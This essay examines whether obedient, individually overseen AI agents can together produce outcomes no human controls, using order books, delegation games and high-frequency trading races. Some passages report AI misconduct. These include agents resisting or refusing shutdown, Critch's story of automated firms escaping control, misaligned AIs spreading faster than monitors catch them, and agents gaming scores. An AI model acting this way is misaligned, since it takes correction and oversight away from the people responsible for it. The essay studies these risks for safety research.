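# Whether competition between individually overseen AI agents erodes human control in aggregate

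## Overseeing one agent and controlling what many do together

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as what price to ask, when to buy and how much to sell. An agent is a program that makes such decisions for someone without approval of each step, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most research on AI safety concerns a single system, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), and one of its central concerns is whether people can direct that system, correct it and switch it off. Competition between many agents raises a further problem, because the agents may together produce an outcome that no principal chose and none can stop alone, even if each principal has full command of its own agent.

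Suppose that a hundred firms trade the same share, each through an agent that does exactly what its firm tells it. Each firm has sensibly told its agent to sell a little if the price drops sharply, and to stop offering to buy while it is dropping. One afternoon the price starts to fall, the agents follow their instructions, and within minutes the share has lost a tenth of its value without any news about the company. No firm wanted this. Any firm can stop its own agent at once, but the other ninety-nine will carry on. Whether people control that market depends on what control means and whose control is in question.

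### Control over one agent and over many

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too. The agent does not have to share anyone's values to meet these conditions. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than a specification of everything people care about.

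Capable agents do not accept shutdown by default. An agent that ranks outcomes by how well they serve some goal will usually serve that goal better running than switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Designers could add a reward for shutting down, but Soares and colleagues proved in a simple model that if the reward is too low, the agent still has a reason to prevent its shutdown, and if it is too high, the agent has a reason to cause its shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody switches it off.

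Per-agent control is a principal's ability to direct, correct and stop its own agent. It requires more than corrigibility, which is the agent's property of not resisting such control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they hold requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Even if a trading program halts as soon as it is told to, its owner may still notice a problem too late, hesitate, or switch off the wrong program. Speed makes these problems worse, and Hammond and colleagues observe that competition pushes traders towards agents that act much faster than the people who oversee them.

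Aggregate control is people's ability, alone or through institutions, to change what many agents produce together. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so a firm can control its own orders while nobody controls the market price. They also argue that several parties can lose control at the same time without a machine gaining any. In one of their examples, a shepherd with a dog has meaningful control of the flock without commanding any single sheep. The hundred firms are in the opposite position, since each fully controls its own agent but nobody controls what the agents produce together.

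### Which outcomes count against control

The fact that nobody chose an outcome is not evidence that anybody lost control. For example, nobody chooses the price of wheat on a given morning. It results from thousands of separate decisions to buy and sell, and buyers and sellers are mostly better off with a price that none of them can set alone. If an unchosen outcome were enough to show a failure of control, every working market would count as one.

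An outcome that the principals do not want is a different matter, and it is hard to identify in hindsight. Disappointment alone is a poor test, since every fall in a share's price disappoints its owners. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that unless someone fixes the intention beforehand, almost any harmful consequence can be called unintended afterwards. He compares this to negligence law, where a court judges an action by what people could have known at the time. A reasonable test, then, is whether the principals would have rejected the result if someone had described it to them in advance. The answer also depends on who is asked. Sellers whose software keeps prices high may be content with the result, but their customers will not be.

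Per-agent control may be enough to correct an unwanted outcome. If one firm's faulty program floods the exchange with orders, the firm can end the problem by switching it off. Per-agent control is insufficient when no principal can correct the outcome alone, because each agent contributes a little and the rest carry on. This can happen even when every agent is obedient. Hammond and colleagues note that agents faithful to different people can still end up in conflict if those people's interests diverge. The pattern can also arise outside markets. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of a population of agents that together amplify a falsehood in a cascade, although none of them would spread it alone.

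An institution may be able to control an outcome that no single principal can. A hundred firms, for example, can each be unable to stop a fall in price that their exchange could halt in a second. Aggregate control is then intact even though per-agent control is not enough.

### Why trading software is a clean test, and where it stops being one

When a capable AI agent takes part in something harmful, it may have resisted or deceived its principal, or it may have obeyed while the harm arose from interactions among many agents. These cases are hard to tell apart if the agent is clever enough to do either.

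With trading software, we can almost entirely rule out the first explanation, that the machines resisted shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can easily make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking people out of using it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes the same point with MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people can shut it down and could not prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. The same is true of a program that buys and sells shares by rule. If a market full of such programs goes wrong, the cause is a bad instruction, a principal who reacted too slowly, or the combined effect of many good instructions.

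Trading software is a clean example, but it is not much like the agents people now worry about. It is corrigible in a thin sense, in that it lacks the ability to deceive its owner, but it will not report a broken off-switch unless someone has written code for that. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language-model system that receives a high-level goal from a human principal, splits it into tasks, acts through tools and revises its plan as results come in, while people check far less often than it acts. A trading program also has a human principal and infrequent checks, but it does not work out its own plan from a broad goal, and it has no picture of its own situation.

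That difference could make things better or worse, because an agent that understood what the other ninety-nine were about to do might hold back from selling or might sell sooner. Its willingness to stop is also less certain. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) cites work in which language-model agents refused to shut down in order to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. In the paper's own formal model, agents that defer to a human when alone stop deferring when other agents are present. The record of automated trading can therefore show that a market may escape its participants' control without any agent resisting anyone, but not how often more capable agents would cause the same problem. It probably also leaves out some problems that only more capable agents could cause.

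Four questions separate the possibilities in any particular case.

1. Did the agents do as their principals told them? If they did not, the case is about a faulty agent, and it teaches little about obedient ones.
2. Could each principal stop its own agent, in the time available and not only in principle?
3. Would one principal's stopping have changed the outcome? This is usually the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun a trading day with one firm missing.
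4. What acted on the whole market? It may have been a rule of the exchange, an order from a regulator, or nothing.

If the agents obeyed their principals, and if each principal could have stopped their own agent but doing so would not have changed the outcome, then every agent was under human control, yet this was not enough to control what the agents did together.

### How an order book works, and how it empties

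Most of the cases take place on an exchange that keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. More than half of the world's financial markets worked this way when Gould, Porter and colleagues surveyed them in *Limit order books* (2010). A trader who sends an order names a quantity and a price. If someone on the other side is already offering that price or a better one, the exchange matches the two immediately at the waiting order's price. If not, the new order joins the list. The exchange fills the orders with the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Owners can cancel waiting orders at any time before a trade, which *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) mentions only in passing but which is very important here.

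An invented book for one share might look like this, with prices in dollars.

| | Price | Shares from market makers | Shares from other traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 10.03 | 400 | 0 |
| | 10.02 | 200 | 100 |
| Offers to buy | 10.00 | 200 | 100 |
| | 9.99 | 400 | 0 |
| | 9.95 | 0 | 200 |
| | 9.80 | 0 | 500 |

Market makers are traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. One who buys a share at 10.00 and sells it at 10.02 earns two cents. According to Gould and colleagues, the market maker risks accumulating shares it does not want and trading with someone who knows something about the share that it does not.

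Now someone sells 500 shares at whatever prices the book offers. The exchange matches 300 of them at 10.00 and 200 at 9.99, so the seller receives 4,998 dollars and the best offer to buy falls by one cent. This market is liquid, meaning a trader can sell a fair amount quickly without moving the price much.

The same sale would move the price further if the market makers cancelled their offers first. They might do so because they had noticed a burst of selling and suspected that the sellers knew something. The remaining offers would be to buy 100 shares at 10.00, 200 at 9.95 and 500 at 9.80. The exchange would match the first 300 shares at the two higher prices and the last 200 at 9.80, so an identical order would move the price by twenty cents instead of one. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) uses "liquidity provision" for placing orders that wait in the book.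 In that sense, liquidity is only a set of offers that their owners have not yet withdrawn.

Suppose another firm has told its agent to sell 300 shares if the price drops below 9.90. The trade at 9.80 triggers that sale, which takes up the last 300 shares that anyone in the table was willing to buy. For the moment, holders cannot sell at any price.

Suppose each of the hundred firms supplies one hundredth of the market makers' offers to buy in this order book, or two shares at 10.00 and four at 9.99. When the price dips, each firm's agent cancels those offers and sells five shares, as instructed. Together the agents cancel offers to buy 600 shares and sell 500, and the last trade is at 9.80.

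If one principal foresees this and stops its agent from selling, the other ninety-nine agents still sell 495 shares in total, the last of them at $9.80. If the principal also orders its agent to keep its offers to buy in place, the agent pays $59.96 for six shares that are worth $58.80 at the last price, which is still $9.80. Nineteen of the hundred principals would have to do both at once to keep the last trade at $9.95, and each of the nineteen would still be down 26 cents on the shares it had bought. Unless the price recovers, each of them does better by leaving the job to the others.

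The off-switch is also a poor tool here because a market maker's agent that has shut down is not offering to buy anything. If all hundred principals panic and switch their agents off, the selling stops, but the 600 shares of demand also stay out of the order book, so the next ordinary investor who wants to sell finds fewer buyers.

Getting nineteen rival firms to agree would take far longer than the fall does. The exchange does not need their agreement, because every order passes through its computers and it can pause trading for all hundred at once under a rule called a circuit breaker.

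## The argument that obedient agents can add up to an outcome nobody chose

The hundred firms selling into a falling market are one instance of a general problem that game theory can describe. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) studied what they call delegation games, in which several principals each hand their decisions to their own agent, and the agents then deal with one another. Only the agents make choices. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents, which represents the goals they pursue, and another for the principals, which represents what the people want.

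In a control failure, an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences. In a cooperation failure, the agents work badly together, even if each does what its principal wants. "Control" here means something slightly different from per-agent control, because the principals in the model cannot intervene once the game has begun. An agent without an off-switch would count as perfectly controlled if it competently pursued its principal's goals. The model still helps us think about obedient agents, because we can assume perfect control and see which problems remain.

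### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take route A, a motorway, or route B, along a beach. Route A is worth 6 to each car and route B 2. If both cars take the same route, they get in each other's way, which lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. We can call the passengers Ana and Ben and suppose for now that both want exactly what their cars pursue. Ana's payoff comes first in each pair.

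| | Ben's car takes A | Ben's car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car takes A | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Ana's car takes B | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

Ana's car does better on A whatever Ben's car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if Ben's car is on A, and 6 instead of 0 if Ben's car is on B. The same holds for Ben's car, so both take A and each passenger gets 3, a total of 6. If one car had taken B instead, the total would have been 8.

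Ana and Ben would not both have agreed to a permanent split, because whoever took B, along the beach, every day would get 2, which is worse than 3 in traffic. They would both have agreed to take turns, which gives each of them 4 on average. But on a day when Ana's car should take B, it can get her 3 instead of 2 by joining Ben's car on A, and it will do so if its instructions are to get her the best ride that day. Ana can reprogram her car or drive herself, but neither gets her more than 3 while Ben's car stays on A.

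A rule that applies to both cars can produce a better outcome. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and a road authority charges 4 for using A and splits the revenue equally between the two passengers. If the cars take different routes, the passenger on A ends up with 6 − 4 + 2 = 4 and the passenger on B with 2 + 2 = 4. Switching from B to A would leave a passenger with only 3, and switching from A to B would leave a passenger with nothing. Each car still pursues its own passenger's interest, but neither has a reason to change route.

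Now suppose Ana's car takes A although she would rather take B and see the beach. That is a control failure caused by poor alignment. With invented numbers, suppose Ana values B at 6 and A at 2, minus 2 if Ben's car is on the same route, but her car still pursues the payoffs in the table. Both cars take A, so Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 3. A car that followed her wishes would take B, and both passengers would get 6. Better control would also remove the congestion, because the passengers wanted different routes.

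But better control does not always help the group. If Ana and Ben both have the preferences in the table, but Ben's car miscalculates the journey and takes B, Ben loses 1 and Ana gains 3. This is also a control failure, caused by poor capability, but it raises the total from 6 to 8.

### How little perfect control guarantees

Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately, both for single agents and for the group.

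- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. The measure first puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale, since doubling every payoff does not change which outcomes are better, and then takes the distance between them. It runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. On the scale that the authors chose for their experiments, Ana's car scores about 0.14 when she prefers the beach.
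- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others do. An agent that picks its best response scores 1, and one that picks its worst scores 0.
- **Collective alignment** is how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the whole group. It reaches 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. The two cars in the table score about 0.35.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the best result available to them. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The two cars score 0 if they both take A and 1 if they take turns. It does not matter how the agents manage this, and the authors mention commitments, communication, norms and institutions as possible means.

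The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose, compared with the best average payoff they could have had:

loss ≤ M + r × [(E − F) + (1 − C) × (W − E)] + R

M is the loss from misalignment between agents and principals, and is zero if every agent is perfectly aligned. W is the best average payoff the agents could reach together, E is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and F is the corresponding payoff for agents as fallible as these. C is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and R corrects for agents that give some principals more weight than others.

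With the payoffs in the table and no mistakes, M and R are zero, r is 1, W is 4, E and F are both 3, and C is 0. The limit is therefore 1, which equals Ana and Ben's average loss from sitting in traffic. All of that loss comes from the cooperation term. Collective alignment limits a different gap, which cooperation cannot close, between the 4 that the cars can reach on average and the 6 that each would get if both could have the motorway to themselves.

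The loss can be much larger even when control is perfect. In some games with two perfectly controlled agents, the only equilibrium provably loses almost everything there is to lose. For example, suppose two agents can each hold back or push ahead. If both hold back, each gets 100 points. If one pushes ahead alone, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. If both push ahead, each gets 1. Pushing ahead always earns an agent one point more, whatever the other does, so two faithful agents both push ahead and each principal gets 1 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same structure that economists see in the race for speed between trading firms.

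Small errors can do just as much damage. For any error rate, however low, there is a game in which flawless agents would reach the ideal outcome but agents with that error rate can end up close to the worst. Even perfectly aligned, capable and cooperative agents may favour some principals over others. Unless they also weigh the principals' interests in the right proportions, the theorem guarantees only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

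These proofs show how bad an outcome can be, but not how often it occurs. In simulations of random games, mostly small ones, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. That confirms the algebra, but random games may not resemble real markets. In real agents, alignment is fairly easy to estimate from a record of outcomes, but estimating capability with the paper's method requires watching the agents act both alone and together, which a market rarely allows.

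### Critch's production web and Christiano's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition could push a real economy into an outcome of this kind. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories about a world with many powerful AI systems instead of one. In the main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and later software that does the work of engineers. Companies that hold out fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, faster than people can follow, and sell the public plenty of cheap goods. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve anyone, and regulators struggle to show any harm because customers seem to benefit. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

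Critch varied the details so that software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure does not depend on who takes which step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down a single system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. Critch thinks both kinds of intervention are valuable and arguably necessary.

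Several readers objected in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, since the software was not serving its owners. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked where an aligned firm would go wrong. He accepted that it would automate and invest as hard as its rivals. But he argued that its wealth would still belong to its shareholders, and he saw no reason for it to use that wealth against them. He also asked why an aligned program running a company would not explain to the board what was coming. Another commenter suggested that many such programs, each aware of the danger, could then negotiate with one another to avoid it.

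Critch replied that competition would lead the boards to give up those conversations. At first the program checks in with its board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells the program to act without checking in, even if the program warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop allowing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. He also regards alignment as a matter of degree, with small shortfalls that can compound, just as 0.9999 is close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

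Christiano saw it as a central example of misalignment when a program keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Christiano expects an aligned program to protect its principal's deeper interests, whereas a corrigible one only has to accept instructions and correction. The program in Critch's reply meets the second standard, because it warns the board and complies when the board overrules it. Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason to want agents that do more than obey, but it does not show that obedient agents are safe together. By the end of Critch's story, however, the companies have well-defended facilities and people cannot stop them, so control of the individual agents has failed too. The story supports a claim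 about obedient agents only up to the point where that control fails.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is for a competitor to keep caring about people. Christiano thought the disadvantage was very small. Suppose that people on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one person reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%, and the person becomes nearly 7,000 times richer.

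Critch accepted that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he expected coordination to take many. In his example, two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares more about efficient production. The group's methods give its culture a small lead, and the other culture copies them to keep up. No single step is large enough to make the leaders negotiate, but the steps accumulate. Christiano could not see why the producers in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves, since a firm that gives its methods away to foreign competitors does worse than one that sells them. Critch answered that automated companies might strike deals that benefit them both, and that the parts of a company that are best at this would be less attached to human interests. That is possible, but it is a conjecture about which parts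 of a company would grow, and given Christiano's arithmetic, those who think the advantage is large have to show that it is.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would let things go so far. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about two fifths of the world's output, so a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and they would have strong reason to if their own AI advisers honestly told them that extinction was coming. Critch still put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single AI. These are personal estimates that he did not derive from a model.

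One commenter described a version in which no agent disobeys or deceives anyone. Two governments overestimate their military AI systems, which sincerely recommend threats of automatic retaliation, and a war then starts too quickly for people to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that AI powerful enough to be in charge of such weapons would be so bad at forecasting the danger. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this disaster requires a failure of individual capability as well as of cooperation, so more capable agents would make it less likely. Greater capability would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents make no mistakes.

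### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) makes a broader argument, which Mohseni recounts in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). The argument is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages needs its people to be healthy and employed, and a company that needs staff has to offer them something, even if neither cares about people.

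If machines take over the work, that protection disappears, even if every machine obeys its owner. Individual owners may regret the result but be unable to prevent it, because an employer who keeps human staff out of goodwill has higher costs than its competitors.

There are several counterarguments, some older than Kulveit's paper. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. But he notes an exception: if energy can be turned into more computing power, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. Barnett (2024) argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Dependence on people may also never end, since new tasks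 for them could keep appearing.

Mohseni answers that human work can add something to production and still be worth less than people need, and that a law protects people only if somebody enforces it. These answers mostly concern AI with goals of its own. For AI that remains a tool, Mohseni concludes that the outcome depends on how the people who control it treat everyone else. Hanson's solution then works for people who own enough to live on, but not for those who have only their work to sell. Obedient AI could leave them worse off without anyone having chosen that outcome.

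### Models in which competition protects people

Competition can also help people when their agents are not obedient. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows how a user could benefit from advisers that are all biased. In its example, a doctor consults several AI models, each backed by a drug company. Every model favours good treatment but also its own company's drugs. If one company's gain is another's loss, the biases cancel out when the models' goals are averaged, leaving only the goal of good treatment.

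Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the models' goals comes within an error ε of the user's goals, even if no single model is close. The makers first fix how their models will converse, and the doctor, who knows this, uses the models as well as she can. If this left her poorly informed, any maker could switch to a model that tells her what she needs to know. Because the weighted average of the makers' goals is close to hers, a change that helps her enough also helps the makers on average, so at least one of them would gain by making it. In equilibrium no maker can gain by changing its model, so the doctor does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

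This version of the result also requires that a single perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action. The result holds without that requirement if the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one. In a further version, the user reports her beliefs truthfully but does not always choose perfectly, and the result depends on how her information fits with the models'.

In a test of the main assumption, a language model judged 1,000 moral scenarios, then judged them again under 100 rewordings of the original prompt. The best weighted average of the rewordings had about 52% less error than the best single one. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was 71 to 75%. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. These results make the assumption plausible when errors point in different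 directions, but it fails if all the models share a bias. If every drug company gains when doctors prescribe more, no weighted average of their models' goals will remove the preference for prescribing too much.

The theorem covers one user whose several advisers have their own aims, not many users whose agents interfere with one another. It doesn't help Ana and Ben, because each car already pursues what its user wants.

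Mohseni examined another hope, that AIs will compete for human partners and so give people a good share of what they produce together. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and an AI that does not care about people gives them only enough to keep their help. Suppose people need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can keep them there only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Competition among AIs can raise the human share no higher than the share of output the AI would lose without people, which falls to zero once AI no longer needs them. Competition among people lowers their share, because human groups that can sell the AI the same input undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. The paper assumes, but does not show, that AI becomes less dependent on people as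 it grows more capable.

Competition can also favour the AIs that care least about people. Suppose an aligned AI leaves people 20% of its resources, a misaligned one leaves them nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% an aligned AI gives up, so the misaligned ones spread. An expected penalty above 20% would stop them. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads, which creates a tipping point.

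Prices may restrain disobedient agents too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to a task that only raises their own score, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so wages fall until firms want as many workers as before. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares partly about profit has a reason to divert less. Workers bear part of the cost of this restraint through lower wages.

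The restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and can lead to more diversion. The economy may then have two equilibria, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked advanced language models for plausible values, and their central answers gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion, but he treats this exercise as exploratory.

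An obedient agent would not divert anything, so the restraint does not apply to it. But Pinter's investors have the same problem as the hundred trading firms. Each investor takes the shared risk as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install, and together they may install too much. If they do, a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The right rule, however, depends on the market. In Pinter's example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry raises human welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it.

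## The race for speed on stock exchanges, and attempts to slow it

The prisoner's dilemma has a close counterpart on stock exchanges, where firms keep buying faster equipment to react to the same news before their rivals do. In this high-frequency trading, the firms' agents hold positions only briefly, and speed decides who profits. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, report that firms pay for microwave links between cities, fibre-optic cables under the oceans, trading rules built into computer chips, and space beside an exchange or even on its roof, among other things. In about ten years the race went from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths.

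### How a price goes stale

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim, explained the race by studying two investments that track the same 500 large American companies: a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade around New York. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, the two prices move almost perfectly together from minute to minute, but over a millisecond the relationship breaks down completely. When one price moves, the other is briefly out of date.

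With invented numbers, this is what happens in that instant.

1. The fund is worth $100.00 a share, and a market maker's agent is offering to sell 100 shares at $100.01.
2. The futures price jumps in Chicago. Anyone who sees the jump can work out that the fund is now worth $100.05, so the offer at $100.01 is stale.
3. The market maker's agent sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, the agents of nine other firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
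4. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If an order to buy comes first, its owner gains 4 cents a share, or $4, at the market maker's expense, and the other eight buyers get nothing.

This is latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping. If all ten firms are equally fast, chance decides whose message the exchange processes first, so the market maker loses the race nine times in ten. That costs it $3.60 on average each time the futures price jumps. If it trades 1,000 shares with ordinary investors between jumps, it has to offer them prices that are worse by roughly a third of a cent per share to break even.

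Budish and colleagues showed that market makers lose money in this way even when everyone learns the news at once and no trader has private information. The exchange treats time as continuous and handles messages one by one, so somebody always arrives first. If every firm doubles its speed, the profit from arriving first is as large as before.

### Why no firm drops out

Suppose two firms share a prize of 6 from such races, and a faster line to the exchange costs 2. If only one firm has the faster line, it wins every race. Firm 1's profit is listed first in each pair.

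| | Firm 2 keeps its old line | Firm 2 buys a faster line |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps its old line | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| Firm 1 buys a faster line | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Firm 1 does better by buying the faster line whatever firm 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if firm 2 doesn't buy, and 1 instead of 0 if firm 2 does. The same is true of firm 2, so both buy, and they spend 4 in total only to split the prize equally, as they did before. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that investors pay for the real race through a wider spread, the gap between the best price to buy at and the best price to sell at.

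Both agents in this example obey their owners, and either owner can switch its agent off. But a firm that does so gives up its profit of 1. Its rival then collects the whole prize by sniping the stale offers, and investors still pay.

If the two firms agreed to keep their old lines, their profits would rise from 1 to 3 each, but investors would still be funding the prize of 6. To help investors, a rule has to shrink the prize, and both firms would have reason to oppose such a rule because their profits would fall from 1 to 0. So although nobody chose this race, some of its participants would rather keep it than have such a rule end it.

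### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary exchange data contain only the orders that traded or joined the order book. They omit failed attempts by firms that arrived too late, so researchers can see the winner's trade but can't see who else raced for it. Aquilina and colleagues had better data because Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares of 350 large companies and included the exchange's replies to firms that had come too late.

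They counted a race when at least two participants competed over the same offer, some trying to trade on it and perhaps others to cancel it, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to answer a message, and the fastest traders needed at least 29 more to respond to it. Messages closer together than these two times combined were almost certainly reactions to the same earlier news.

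The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A share's races lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about a fifth of its trading volume. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

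Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the trading against stale offers but had posted only about 42% of those offers, so much of the racing consisted of these six taking offers from everyone else. Only about one race in ten ended with the owner cancelling the offer in time.

The average race was worth about £2, and in one race out of five the winner was losing money a second later. Over a year, the races were worth about £60 million in total in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, or from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. For 2020, when the pandemic made trading heavier and prices more volatile, they estimated $7 billion, with a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion. The global estimates exclude futures, bonds and currencies, so the true total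 could be larger. They also depend on other exchanges resembling London in 2015, which nobody can check without the same kind of data.

The races work like a tax on investors of about half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Ordinary savers would hardly notice it, but large funds might, because Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

Newer research provides more evidence about speed than about money. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that activity at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, clustered on the same timescale as the London races. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm it. On the crypto exchange Binance, traders who exploit price differences used to leave 70 to 80 milliseconds between the first and second steps of a deal. *A Truckload of Satoshis*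 (2026) found that almost all of this trading now takes less than 10 milliseconds and that the profit per deal has fallen, as one would expect if more traders were competing.

Bartlett and McCrary (2016) found little evidence of sniping in American trades priced from the official public feed, which lags behind the exchanges' own feeds. They tested only whether fast traders exploit people who rely on the slow feed, whereas the London races included any contest over a stale offer, so both results can be right.

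### The case for fast trading

Speed also helps market makers, who can offer better prices if they expect to cancel outdated quotes before others trade on them. Aquilina and colleagues accept that automation has clearly made trading cheaper, although most of the improvement seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before the race reached its present speeds.

To separate the good effects of fast trading from the bad, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a machine-learning model to recognise it from public data, using Nasdaq records that identify the fast traders in 120 American shares in 2009. They then applied the model to more than 8,000 shares from 2010 to 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in fast trading that posts offers was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in fast trading that takes other people's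 offers was associated with 38% higher spreads. The paper does not treat these numbers as precise causal effects, since market conditions also influence where fast firms trade.

Some natural experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites several that use the effective spread, a measure of what people actually pay to trade immediately. Effective spreads fell by 2.6% when rain or snow disrupted some latency arbitrage in the United States, by 2.0% when a Swedish exchange sold a faster connection that helped market makers manage their holdings, and by 10% after a Japanese exchange made its whole system faster.

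Costs fell when exchanges slowed down snipers, when they sped up market makers, and, in Japan, when the system became faster for everyone. Menkveld and Zoican, whose model Indriawan and colleagues discuss, explain why a faster exchange could help or hurt. It lets market makers correct their prices sooner, but it also makes them encounter snipers more often. Which effect is larger depends on how often news arrives compared with ordinary traders. A rule that slows everyone down could therefore raise costs in some markets.

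### What such speeds leave of human review

Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, in *Nanosecond Microstructure*, measured reaction times in a popular futures contract on the German exchange Eurex from January to August 2025. The fastest reactions clustered between 0.11 and 0.12 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel 35 metres. A second group of fast traders took about 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds. The remaining traders, most of whom presumably also used software, typically took between a tenth and a quarter of a second.

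To be this fast, firms use chips that can run only simple conditional rules, such as buying when a price crosses a threshold. The agent hardly decides anything when it trades, because a person already made the decision by choosing the rule. The chip can react more than a million times in the fifth of a second a person might need to press a button.

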